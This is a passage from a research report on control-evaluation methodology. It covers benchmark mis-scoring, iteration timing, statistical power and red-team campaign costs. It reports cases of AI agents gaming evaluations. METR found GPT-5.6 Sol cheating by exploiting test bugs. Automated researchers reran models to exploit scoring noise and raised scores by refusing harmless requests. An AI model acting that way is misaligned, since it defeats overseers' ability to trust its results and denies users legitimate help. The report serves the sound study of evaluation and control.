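Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, rechecked 150 runs that five older benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the runs had been wrongly recorded as failures. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the scoring software rejected its work, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken.

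The errors depended on the kind of environment. Five of the 23 runs on AssistantBench, which uses the live web, failed because of obstacles such as dead search engines and tests meant to keep out bots. On the original OSWorld, the software rejected 14% of runs because it didn't recognise a valid solution. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts on WorkArena, where the software checks specific fields in business records. That was only 24 runs, too few to rule out a 10% error rate, but the result makes sense because scoring is easier in a closed environment where success means putting particular values in particular places.

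Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they couldn't measure how often the software accepts bad work. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route but the software checks only the stops along the way, so an agent can get credit for a driving route. The benchmark's builders searched for such loopholes with people, AI-written tests and trial runs by strong agents. They needed all three because agents find solutions the task's writer never thought of.

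### When the model cheats

An agent may also exploit a loophole on purpose. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran into this in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

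METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Its estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

- When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
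- When it discarded the runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left several of the longest and most informative tasks with no data.

Cheating can distort a usefulness score in a similar way. Suppose the software counts 80 tasks as solved without a safeguard, but the model cheated on 10 of them. A safeguard prevents the cheating and leaves the honest work alone, so the count falls to 70. The usefulness score is then 70/80, or about 0.88, even though the safeguard removed no useful work. If the researchers count cheating as failure, the score is 1.0. But they have to find the cheating first, and they can't rely on the scoring software for this because it counted those 10 tasks as solved. Someone has to look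 at the runs, or build and check another detector.

### What shared libraries save

Researchers who build a setting from scratch need a safe environment for the agent, a way to connect it to tools, a scorer and a record of each run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a free software framework that provides these as reusable parts, along with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and a viewer for following runs. Inspect is designed for AI evaluations in general, while ControlArena does a similar job for control research.

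Shared tools can save a small team a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute says that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, retired its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that "would take us months to build ourselves", including secure environments for running agents. A researcher who corrects a faulty test in a shared library can also correct it for everyone else, though a mistake that nobody notices will affect every team that uses the library.

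Logs may be as valuable as the ready-made tasks, because they let researchers correct a score without new runs. Dong and colleagues did their entire audit using published records of old runs. A control team could do the same if it recorded enough, but common software doesn't guarantee that. In release notes for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute warns that some recordings of human participants' work will be missing with older sandbox providers, the services that supply the isolated computers.

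Hardware and resources may also affect coding results, so *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), documents those behind its scores. CAIS also found and fixed several problems in Harbor, the shared framework it was using.

The harness, meaning the software that connects a model to its task and manages its memory, can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles with a standard harness that lets a model keep notes, and 99.9% on the same puzzles with one that also preserves its reasoning between requests. Two teams could therefore use the same ControlArena tasks and the same model and still test attackers of very different strength. A library's default harness may not bring out the model's full ability, and the best choice may change with the next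 model.

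## Timing one iteration and counting its cost

Software can score a programming exercise in under a minute, but scoring is only one part of an iteration. Someone also has to build the setting, obtain attacks, change the safeguard, run the tasks, check some results by hand and decide what to try next. These steps take anywhere from minutes to months, and not all of them recur in every iteration.

### The stages of an iteration

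| Stage | Who or what can do it | How often it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Build the setting | People, with help from shared libraries | Once per setting, and again when the threat or the models change |
| Obtain attacks | Software can replay stored attacks, but new ones mostly need people | Every outer round |
| Change the safeguard | A person or an AI agent | Every iteration |
| Run the tasks | Software | Every iteration |
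| Score the results | Software, if success has a definite test | Every iteration |
| Check by hand | People, with AI models picking out suspicious runs | Now and then, and whenever a score looks odd |
| Decide what to change | A person or an AI agent | Every iteration |

Redwood Research, an organisation that specialises in control, calls the lack of good settings "a key bottleneck" in its survey *An overview of areas of control work*. It thinks that iterating in a good setting, once one exists, "seems pretty scalable". It suggests that about a third of the field's resources should go into developing and using settings.

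AISI gives three requirements that make settings hard to build. The strongest models must do the honest work reasonably well and weaker models much worse, or a developer could use a weaker model that it trusts. The harmful goal must not need any tool that the honest work doesn't, or defenders could flag every use of that tool. The setting's designers must also be able to tell both attackers and defenders what the harmful goals might be. A setting can stop meeting the first requirement as weaker models improve, so even a good one may not stay useful for long.

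Researchers may also have to return to this stage if they start to worry about a new kind of attack, because it may require different tasks. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, which draws on work with AISI on such a sketch, points out that the tasks have to contain whatever an attack would use.

The running stage is automatic but can be expensive. If a team has enough computers to run all its tasks at once, an iteration takes only as long as the slowest task, but the team still pays for all of them. One pass through OSWorld 2.0 costs about $7,800, so 20 iterations would cost about $156,000. A set of short programming problems would cost far less.

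The last two stages depend on the decision being made. An AI agent can compare two scores and choose which version of a monitor to develop further. Deciding whether a safeguard is good enough to rely on is harder to automate. *Takeaways* describes how its author used to imagine a control evaluation as a box that takes in a red team, a safeguard and some computing power and produces a reliable bound on risk. After working through the details, the author no longer puts "much faith in any mechanical process", because every step involves assumptions that experiments can't settle.

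### A fast loop with published timings

The best-documented fast loop comes from alignment research. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published their study of automated researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, with enough detail to work out how long an iteration took. The agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters) out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

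Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour, after four others had surveyed the literature for them. An agent went through the same cycle each time:

1. It read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web and chose a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on test data.
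4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end Nvidia processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to read.

This went on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. The teams tried between 44 and 221 methods per behaviour. A team that tried 150 methods in the full 48 hours would have finished one about every 19 minutes, with each agent taking 1.6 hours per method. Training would then account for less than a third of an iteration, and the rest would go on reading, writing, approval and scoring. (If the team stopped early, its iterations were shorter than this.)

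#### The score

The agents were trying to raise a single number. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The same formula would work for control. A safeguard whose safety score rises from 0.80 to 0.90 has also closed half the gap to 1.

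Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares (the nth root of the product of n shares). Suppose a method closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 37%, but the geometric mean is 29%. If it makes no progress on the third, the ordinary average only falls to 33%, but the geometric mean falls to zero. So an agent couldn't get a good score by working on the easy benchmarks and ignoring the hard one.

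The scoring program treated usefulness only as a pass-or-fail check. It disqualified a method if the trained model did clearly worse than the original on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The check usually missed drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and still passed. A control team that checked usefulness the same way could lose a lot of honest work without noticing.

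#### The results

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each behaviour, the best method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues report that the agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours). Times ranged from almost nothing for reward hacking to 14.5 hours for jailbreaks. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' average time for the other four was 8.6 hours.

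The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model usage fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for a person who spent the full eight hours on one idea. But the $4 doesn't include the cost of the processors that trained the models. In an earlier Anthropic study, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including computing. At that rate, a 48-hour run with five agents would cost about $5,300. The two studies used different tasks, so this is only a rough guide.

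The hourly figure also excludes human preparation. Before accepting a benchmark, the team read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten behaviours, the team may have had to read 2,000 to 3,000 items before the fast loop could start.

### How far to trust the comparison

The human researchers each wrote a proposal for the team to implement, but had no chance to see the score and try again. In 6.4 hours, a team of agents working at the rate above would have tried about 20 methods. So the result may be stronger evidence that repeated attempts help than that AI agents have better ideas than people. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

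Luck also inflated the agents' result, because it was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. When a model gets half the questions right on a 200-question benchmark, the standard deviation of its score is about 3.5 points, so the highest score would be about 9 points too high. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Some agents tried to exploit the noise by rerunning the same model in the hope of a better score. These reruns made up 26 of the 39 methods flagged for cheating, out of 1,601 in total. The results on the unseen benchmark are good evidence that the improvements were real, but their size is less certain.

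The loop worked only because each team had several benchmarks to improve at once. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model is reading. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that it hadn't trained for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

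They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each working on a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average to the ones they hadn't seen. The agents also found that refusing more requests, including harmless ones, was an easy way to raise some of the scores. A control researcher who keeps adjusting a monitor in one setting, against one set of stored attacks, is in much the same position as these teams. (The wider dispute over optimising proxies belongs to *When a better score does not mean more safety*.)

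The earlier Anthropic study is another warning. The task was to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, and to close as much as possible of the gap between the teacher's performance and what the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, but the gain vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

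#### Later iterations bought less

Across the ten runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. Chen and colleagues also tested a few methods from different parts of the leaderboard with Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. For deception, the method from the middle of the leaderboard did slightly better than the winner, but the difference was within the margin of error.

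This test was small, with four methods for each of two behaviours, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the returns flatten out. If they do, running the loop faster is most valuable early on, when a few dozen attempts can yield most of the total returns.

#### Larger models took longer

Chen and colleagues also ran the loop on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, each with its own eight H100 processors (the H200's predecessor). The agents submitted 341 versions of the smaller model, and the team scored 227 versions of the larger one. Each version took about 6 agent-hours (47 processor-hours) for the smaller model and 9 agent-hours (71 processor-hours) for the larger. The main experiment used at most 1.6 processor-hours per method if a team tried 150 methods.

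Much of the extra time produced no improvement. The winning version of the 72-billion-parameter model came 80 hours before the end of the run, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it.

Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to slow the loop further. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers might need many such runs to observe them reliably. The same would apply to a control setting where the attack takes place over a long project. Chen and colleagues suggest using their agents to improve scores on control benchmarks, but they haven't tried it.

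### What is known about timing in control

A control iteration could well be quicker than one of theirs. Rewriting a monitor's instructions takes minutes and needs no training, and the whole cycle might fit into an hour if the programming tasks are short. But this is a guess. AISI's list of research problems estimates how many people a project needs, but not how long its experiments take. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a review by the research organisation FAR.AI of a conference it held with Redwood Research, describes the field's growth but doesn't give the time or cost of an iteration. UK AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* still lists realistic evaluations for iterating on designs as an area that needs more research.

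The field's advocates say that its iterations are fast, but they haven't documented this in these reviews and agendas. Teams presumably know how long their own experiments take, and they could easily publish the hours and cost with each result.

Redwood Research is also unsure how useful it is to keep refining techniques in settings that researchers have already explored, such as APPS programming problems and simple bash tasks. These settings are among the quickest to run, so researchers may have the least left to learn in the settings where they can iterate fastest.

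For the outer loop, *ControlConf 2026* mentions that David Rein of METR spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Outside control, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews how organisers brief the people and AI agents who attack AI systems. The instructions it covers gave people between 30 minutes and two weeks. *Jailbreak defence measured round by round* gives the red-teaming hours for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

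Two people working 40-hour weeks for three weeks put in 240 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, that would cost $36,000, compared with $960 in model charges for one of their 48-hour runs. The $36,000 doesn't include the time needed to arrange access, repair what the testers broke and test the repairs.

### When the outer loop sets the pace

Suppose a team runs 20 inner iterations of 2 hours each, then sends the result to a red team for an outer round that lasts six weeks. These numbers are invented, but six weeks is plausible if three weeks of attacks lead to three weeks of repair and retesting. The inner iterations take 40 hours and the outer round takes 1,008, so the whole cycle takes 1,048 hours.

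If better software makes the inner iterations ten times faster, they take 4 hours in total and the cycle takes 1,012 hours, a saving of 36 hours, or about 3%. Even if the inner iterations took no time, the saving would be less than 4%. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Halving the outer round would save 504 hours, 14 times as much as the faster software.

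The 3% figure is based on calendar time, which includes nights and weekends in the outer round. If a researcher has to supervise the inner iterations, working hours are a fairer measure. At 40 hours a week, the six-week outer round takes 240 of the cycle's 280 working hours. The same improvement then saves 13%, which is worthwhile, though the outer round still takes most of the time.

Inner iteration speed matters much more to a team that makes hundreds of changes between outer rounds. With 500 inner iterations of 2 hours each, the cycle takes 2,008 calendar hours, and making the iterations ten times faster saves 900 hours, or 45%. However, the team may spend those 500 iterations defending against attacks that a real adversary would no longer use.

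The team could also keep its 40 hours and make 200 iterations instead of 20. The benefit depends on how much the later iterations add, and in the runs by Chen and colleagues they added less than the early ones. It might be better to use the extra speed to cover more settings, which would guard against the failure of the single-benchmark teams.

To shorten the outer loop, researchers would need a faster source of new attacks. Redwood Research suggests a contest in which some competitors submit attacks, others submit safeguards, and software tests them against each other. People would still have to invent the entries, but each new safeguard could face the latest attacks within hours of its submission. The contest would need a setting with clear rules that leave little to the judges' discretion, and Redwood Research already considers good settings scarce.

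## How many test runs it takes to see an improvement

Before keeping a new version of a safeguard, a researcher has to know whether it is better or only scored higher by chance. Jarmak (2026) reports in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 over a family of five tasks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. A lead of 0.300 on a single task was enough to account for the whole difference. When Jarmak then ran every task three times with each configuration, the overall lead fell to 0.0035, and the two configurations scored exactly the same on that task.

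### Sampling error

If a safeguard lets through 20 of 100 attacks, its true failure rate is probably near 20%, but another 100 attacks of the same kind might have given 16% or 25%. The standard error measures how far such a result typically falls from the true rate. For a proportion p measured over n independent runs,

standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

For a measured rate of 20% over 100 runs, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 12% to 28%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

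A comparison of two versions contains the error of both:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

In *Scoring safety and usefulness together*, system A let through 20% of attacks and system B let through 8%. With 100 attacks per system, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points. The 12-point gap is 2.5 times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The usefulness gap is less certain. A solved 76 of 100 tasks and B solved 68, a difference of 8 points with a standard error of 6.3. Two equally useful systems would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

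These are textbook formulas, but papers on language models often leave out error bars. Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, adapted the formulas for language model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its designers could have asked, so the error bars show how well the result should carry over to similar questions.

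The usual error bars are too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails if a safeguard stops every attack, because p and the standard error are then both zero, even after only 20 attacks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case would run from 0% to 16%.

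### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an improvement of a given size when it exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, which means a test that reports a difference between two equally good versions only 5% of the time. For two versions with true failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed for each version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

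This is Miller's sample-size formula for the simplest case, with separate tasks for each version and a yes-or-no result from each run. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the additional 0.84 raises the chance of detecting a real gap from 50% to 80%.

Detecting a drop in the failure rate (the share of attacks let through) from 20% to 10% takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 runs per version. With only 100 runs per version, the researcher would miss the improvement about half the time.

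A fall from 10% to 5% takes about 432 runs per version (435 under a common variant of the formula that pools the two rates). The old version again fails twice as often as the new one, but the gap is only 5 points. The table extends the calculation to lower rates:

| Failure rate falls from | Runs per version | Expected failures, old version | Expected failures, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 197 | 39 | 20 |
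| 10% to 5% | 432 | 43 | 22 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 903 | 45 | 23 |
| 2.5% to 1.25% | 1,845 | 46 | 23 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 | 23 |

The expected number of failures hardly changes from row to row. A researcher needs around 40 to 47 failures of the old version to see a halving of the failure rate, and these take more runs to collect as the safeguard gets better. A team that starts at a 20% failure rate and halves it four times needs more runs for the fourth comparison than for the first three combined. So the inner loop slows down as the safeguard improves, even if each run takes the same time.

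Jarmak points out that tests with low power also exaggerate the improvements they find. With 100 runs per version, a fall from 10% to 5% has about a 27% chance of reaching significance. The measured gap has to be at least about 7 points to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true 5-point gain by at least 40%. A team that keeps only its significant results would overestimate its progress.

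### Rare failures and clean results

Kaur applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per version with a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has a 22.6% chance of detecting this change. On average, the old version would fail about five of those requests and the new one two or three, and luck can easily hide or reverse this difference.

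None of the eight test suites that Kaur examined reached 80% power to detect a halving of a 1% failure rate. The largest, with 2,100 questions, reached 59.3%. For a halving of an 8% rate, four of the eight reached 80%. Kaur had to assume these failure rates because companies publish few real ones for their leading models, but any plausible rates would show a similar contrast between common and rare failures.

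A test with no failures is still compatible with a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. With 520 runs, this chance falls to 5% when p is 0.57%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or 57 successful attacks in every 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this limit. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no failures.

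A result with no failures is more informative when failures are common enough that we would expect to see some. With 520 prompts, seeing no failures is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to show that one version's failure rate is below 1% but too small to compare two versions.

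Physicists and chemists have methods for estimating the probability of events too rare to wait for, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adapting them to language models. These methods might eventually reduce the number of test runs needed to measure rare failures.

### Related runs count for less

The calculations so far assume that each run is independent. Control researchers often run the same task several times, or try several versions of the same attack, and the results tend to agree. If one attempt to slip a fault past a monitor fails, a slightly reworded attempt will probably fail too. The standard correction multiplies the required number of runs by

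1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. If ρ is 0, the runs are independent, and if it is 1, every repeat gives the same result. Dividing the actual number of runs by the same factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would carry as much information.

With ten repeats per task and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 826 runs instead of 435. A team that stopped at 435 would have an effective sample size of 229.

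An agent's results on repeated runs of the same task are often much more strongly correlated than this. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. At ρ = 0.5, with ten repeats per task, the number of runs needed would rise from 435 to about 2,390.

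Those correlations are for honest work, and attacks may behave differently. Some evidence suggests that safety failures also cluster. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples, while a small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures.

Miller found that correcting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error of one Anthropic model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

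A team with a fixed number of runs should therefore usually spread them over as many tasks as it can. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 runs when the variance between tasks is five times the variance between repeats of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

Researchers also have to make clear what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out how often a single answer was harmful, which is what a user would want to know.

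More runs don't reduce an error that all the runs share. If an AI model judges the results, the choice of judge introduces such an error, because another judge might have reached different verdicts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that this error stays the same however many items the researcher adds. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications, one of them to safety, because they ignored variation from sources such as the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions.

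### Why an attack campaign counts as one trial

A skilled red-teamer may make a hundred attempts on a safeguard, using each failure to plan the next attempt. Kaur counts all hundred as one trial because they depend on each other. For example, an attacker who never thinks of the right approach will miss it every time. To get a second trial, the team has to start again with a different attacker or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

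One campaign can still provide a lot of evidence if it separates risky systems from acceptable ones as sharply as the better attack in *Scoring safety and usefulness together*. If its success rate is q₁ against risky systems and q₀ against acceptable ones, the evidence from a failed campaign, measured in bits, is

log₂[(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)]

At the illustrative rates of 0.9 and 0.1 used there, this is log₂(9), or 3.17 bits. Each bit doubles the odds that the system is acceptable. If the two systems failed on 0.1% and 0.05% of prompts, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. Bits from independent campaigns add up, so two failed campaigns would multiply the odds by 81.

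Real rates are hard to get. To estimate q₁, a team has to run the campaign against a system it knows to be vulnerable. Kaur says AI companies often build such systems but almost never report how often the attack succeeds. Estimating q₀ is harder because the team needs a system it knows to be acceptable. Estimating either rate precisely also takes several campaigns, since even five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

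A few campaigns can reveal a very large improvement between versions. If the red team's success rate fell from 90% to 10%, seven campaigns against each version would detect the change about 84% of the time. But a three-week campaign with two people takes an estimated 240 hours of work, as calculated earlier, so 14 campaigns would take 3,360 hours. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% would take about 59 campaigns per version, which no team is likely to run. Red teams therefore often record more than success or failure, such as how many vulnerabilities they find per hour, which *Jailbreak defence measured round by round* applies to Constitutional Classifiers.

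### Comparing versions on the same tasks

Researchers can often save runs by testing both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results one by one. For example, a team might replay 200 stored attacks, of which the old version lets through 20 and the new version 10. If the team treats these as two separate samples, the 5-point gap is only 1.9 standard errors and just misses significance. The individual results are more revealing:

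| | New version stops the attack | New version lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Old version stops the attack | 178 | 2 |
| Old version lets it through | 12 | 8 |

The versions agree on 186 attacks, which therefore don't help to choose between them. They disagree on 14, and the new version did better on 12 of those. McNemar's test checks whether such a lopsided split could easily be chance:

(|12 − 2| − 1)² ÷ (12 + 2) = 5.8

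A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the same 200 attacks are now enough.

Pairing saves more runs when the two versions are more similar. To see a fall from 10% to 5%, a team needs about 150 attacks instead of 432 if the new version stops everything the old one did. If 2% of all attacks get past the new version but not the old one, the team needs about 275. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically halves the variance, which halves the number of runs needed.

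Repeating each task can make even smaller improvements detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the smallest significant difference is about 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

Repeats are still useful despite the advice to add tasks instead, because a team eventually runs out of tasks and can then reduce the error only by repeating them. They are especially useful in a paired comparison, because much of the variation between easy and hard tasks cancels out. For the same reason, the estimate of 2,390 runs is too high for paired tests, where the correlation that matters is between repeated measurements of the difference between the two versions.

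Pairing works only if both systems get the same tasks. A review of one of Jarmak's designs found that one system would have worked on a modified copy of the code and the other on the original, so Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid. In control research, pairing suits the inner loop, where the attacks are stored. It is harder in the outer loop, where new attacks may have no counterparts to be paired with.

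### Deciding in advance what counts

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest improvement a team wants to detect, which the team should choose before seeing any results. Jarmak recommends choosing the smallest change that would alter a decision. If a 2-point gain wouldn't justify adopting a new monitor, the team doesn't need a test that can detect it. Calculating statistical power afterwards from the observed gain is circular, because a small gain will always make the test look too weak.

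*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a test of a chatbot safety layer that followed this advice. The researchers compared each model with and without the layer on the same conversations. They set the smallest effect that would matter at roughly the size of a fall from 10% to 5%, and calculated that they needed at least 197 conversations per model for 80% power to detect it. A control team could plan a test of a monitor the same way.

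Teams that try many versions also need to correct for the number of comparisons they make. If 20 changes have no effect and a team tests each one separately, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, adjusts for every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the write-up. Under Holm's procedure, one of its methods, the best-looking of 20 results has to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. Detecting a drop from 10% to 5% then takes about 822 runs per version instead of 432.

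Separating the search from the test can take fewer runs. The team tries its 20 versions on a modest number of tasks, picks the most promising one, then compares it once with the old version on fresh tasks. The final comparison needs no correction because the team makes only one. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they scored each winning method on a benchmark their agents had never seen.

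A simple check on the whole procedure is to compare a version with itself. If two sets of runs on the same safeguard differ by 4 points, a 4-point gain for the next version is poor evidence of progress. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this check, along with cases with a known difference.

A test that finds no significant loss of usefulness may also have been too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument* therefore sets limits in advance and tests whether the difference lies within them. If a system solves 80% of tasks, showing with 80% power that a safeguard lowers that rate by less than 5 percentage points takes about 790 runs per version without pairing. A limit of 2 points takes almost 5,000. Pairing greatly reduces these numbers if the safeguard rarely changes the outcome of a task, but measuring usefulness may still take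 more runs than measuring safety.

### Long runs slow the loop

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary by chance. They ran agents built on three open models ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 runs in total. The gap between an agent's best and worst passes through the benchmark ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation remained even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model choose the same words every time. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text, and a small difference in wording could lead the agent to a different file and then a different result.

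Given the typical variation they found, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 passes over the 500 tasks for each version, or 4,500 agent runs. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs. These numbers account only for the randomness between passes over the same tasks. Wang argues that such calculations leave out the uncertainty about whether other tasks would have given the same result.

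Control researchers need fewer runs to detect a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, but without pairing they still need 864 across both versions. On short programming problems that take a minute each, 50 machines would finish these runs in about 17 minutes. If each run takes two hours, the same machines need about 35 hours. At the $72 per task that OSWorld 2.0 cost with its strongest agent, the comparison would cost about $62,000. In the best case, pairing could reduce it to 300 runs, which would take 12 hours at two hours per run and cost $21,600. The researchers would still have to run honest tasks to measure usefulness.

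At 35 hours each, the 20 inner iterations in the example from *Timing one iteration and counting its cost* would take about four weeks instead of 40 hours, which is no longer short compared with the six-week outer round. A team can save some of that time by reusing the old version's results instead of rerunning it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that it takes about 185 items to detect a rise to 10% from a known rate of 5%, less than half as many as each version needs when both rates are unknown. But the old rate has to come from a much larger test, and any error in it will affect every later comparison.

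Teams can also look only for large improvements at first. Detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 20% to 5% takes about 73 runs per version, so a researcher with a weak safeguard and several promising ideas can make quick progress even with long tasks. Progress is harder once the safeguard stops 95% of attacks and each new idea might add only a percentage point or two. Detecting an improvement from 95% to 96% takes about 6,700 unpaired runs per version, and a hundred long tasks can't provide that many independent runs.

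## Jailbreak defence measured round by round

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, have the best-documented series of attacks and repairs of any AI safeguard. In 2025, Anthropic paid outsiders to break successive versions and published how many attempts they made, how often they succeeded and what each version cost to run. In control research terms, each round is an iteration of the outer loop.

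### The 2025 design and its tests

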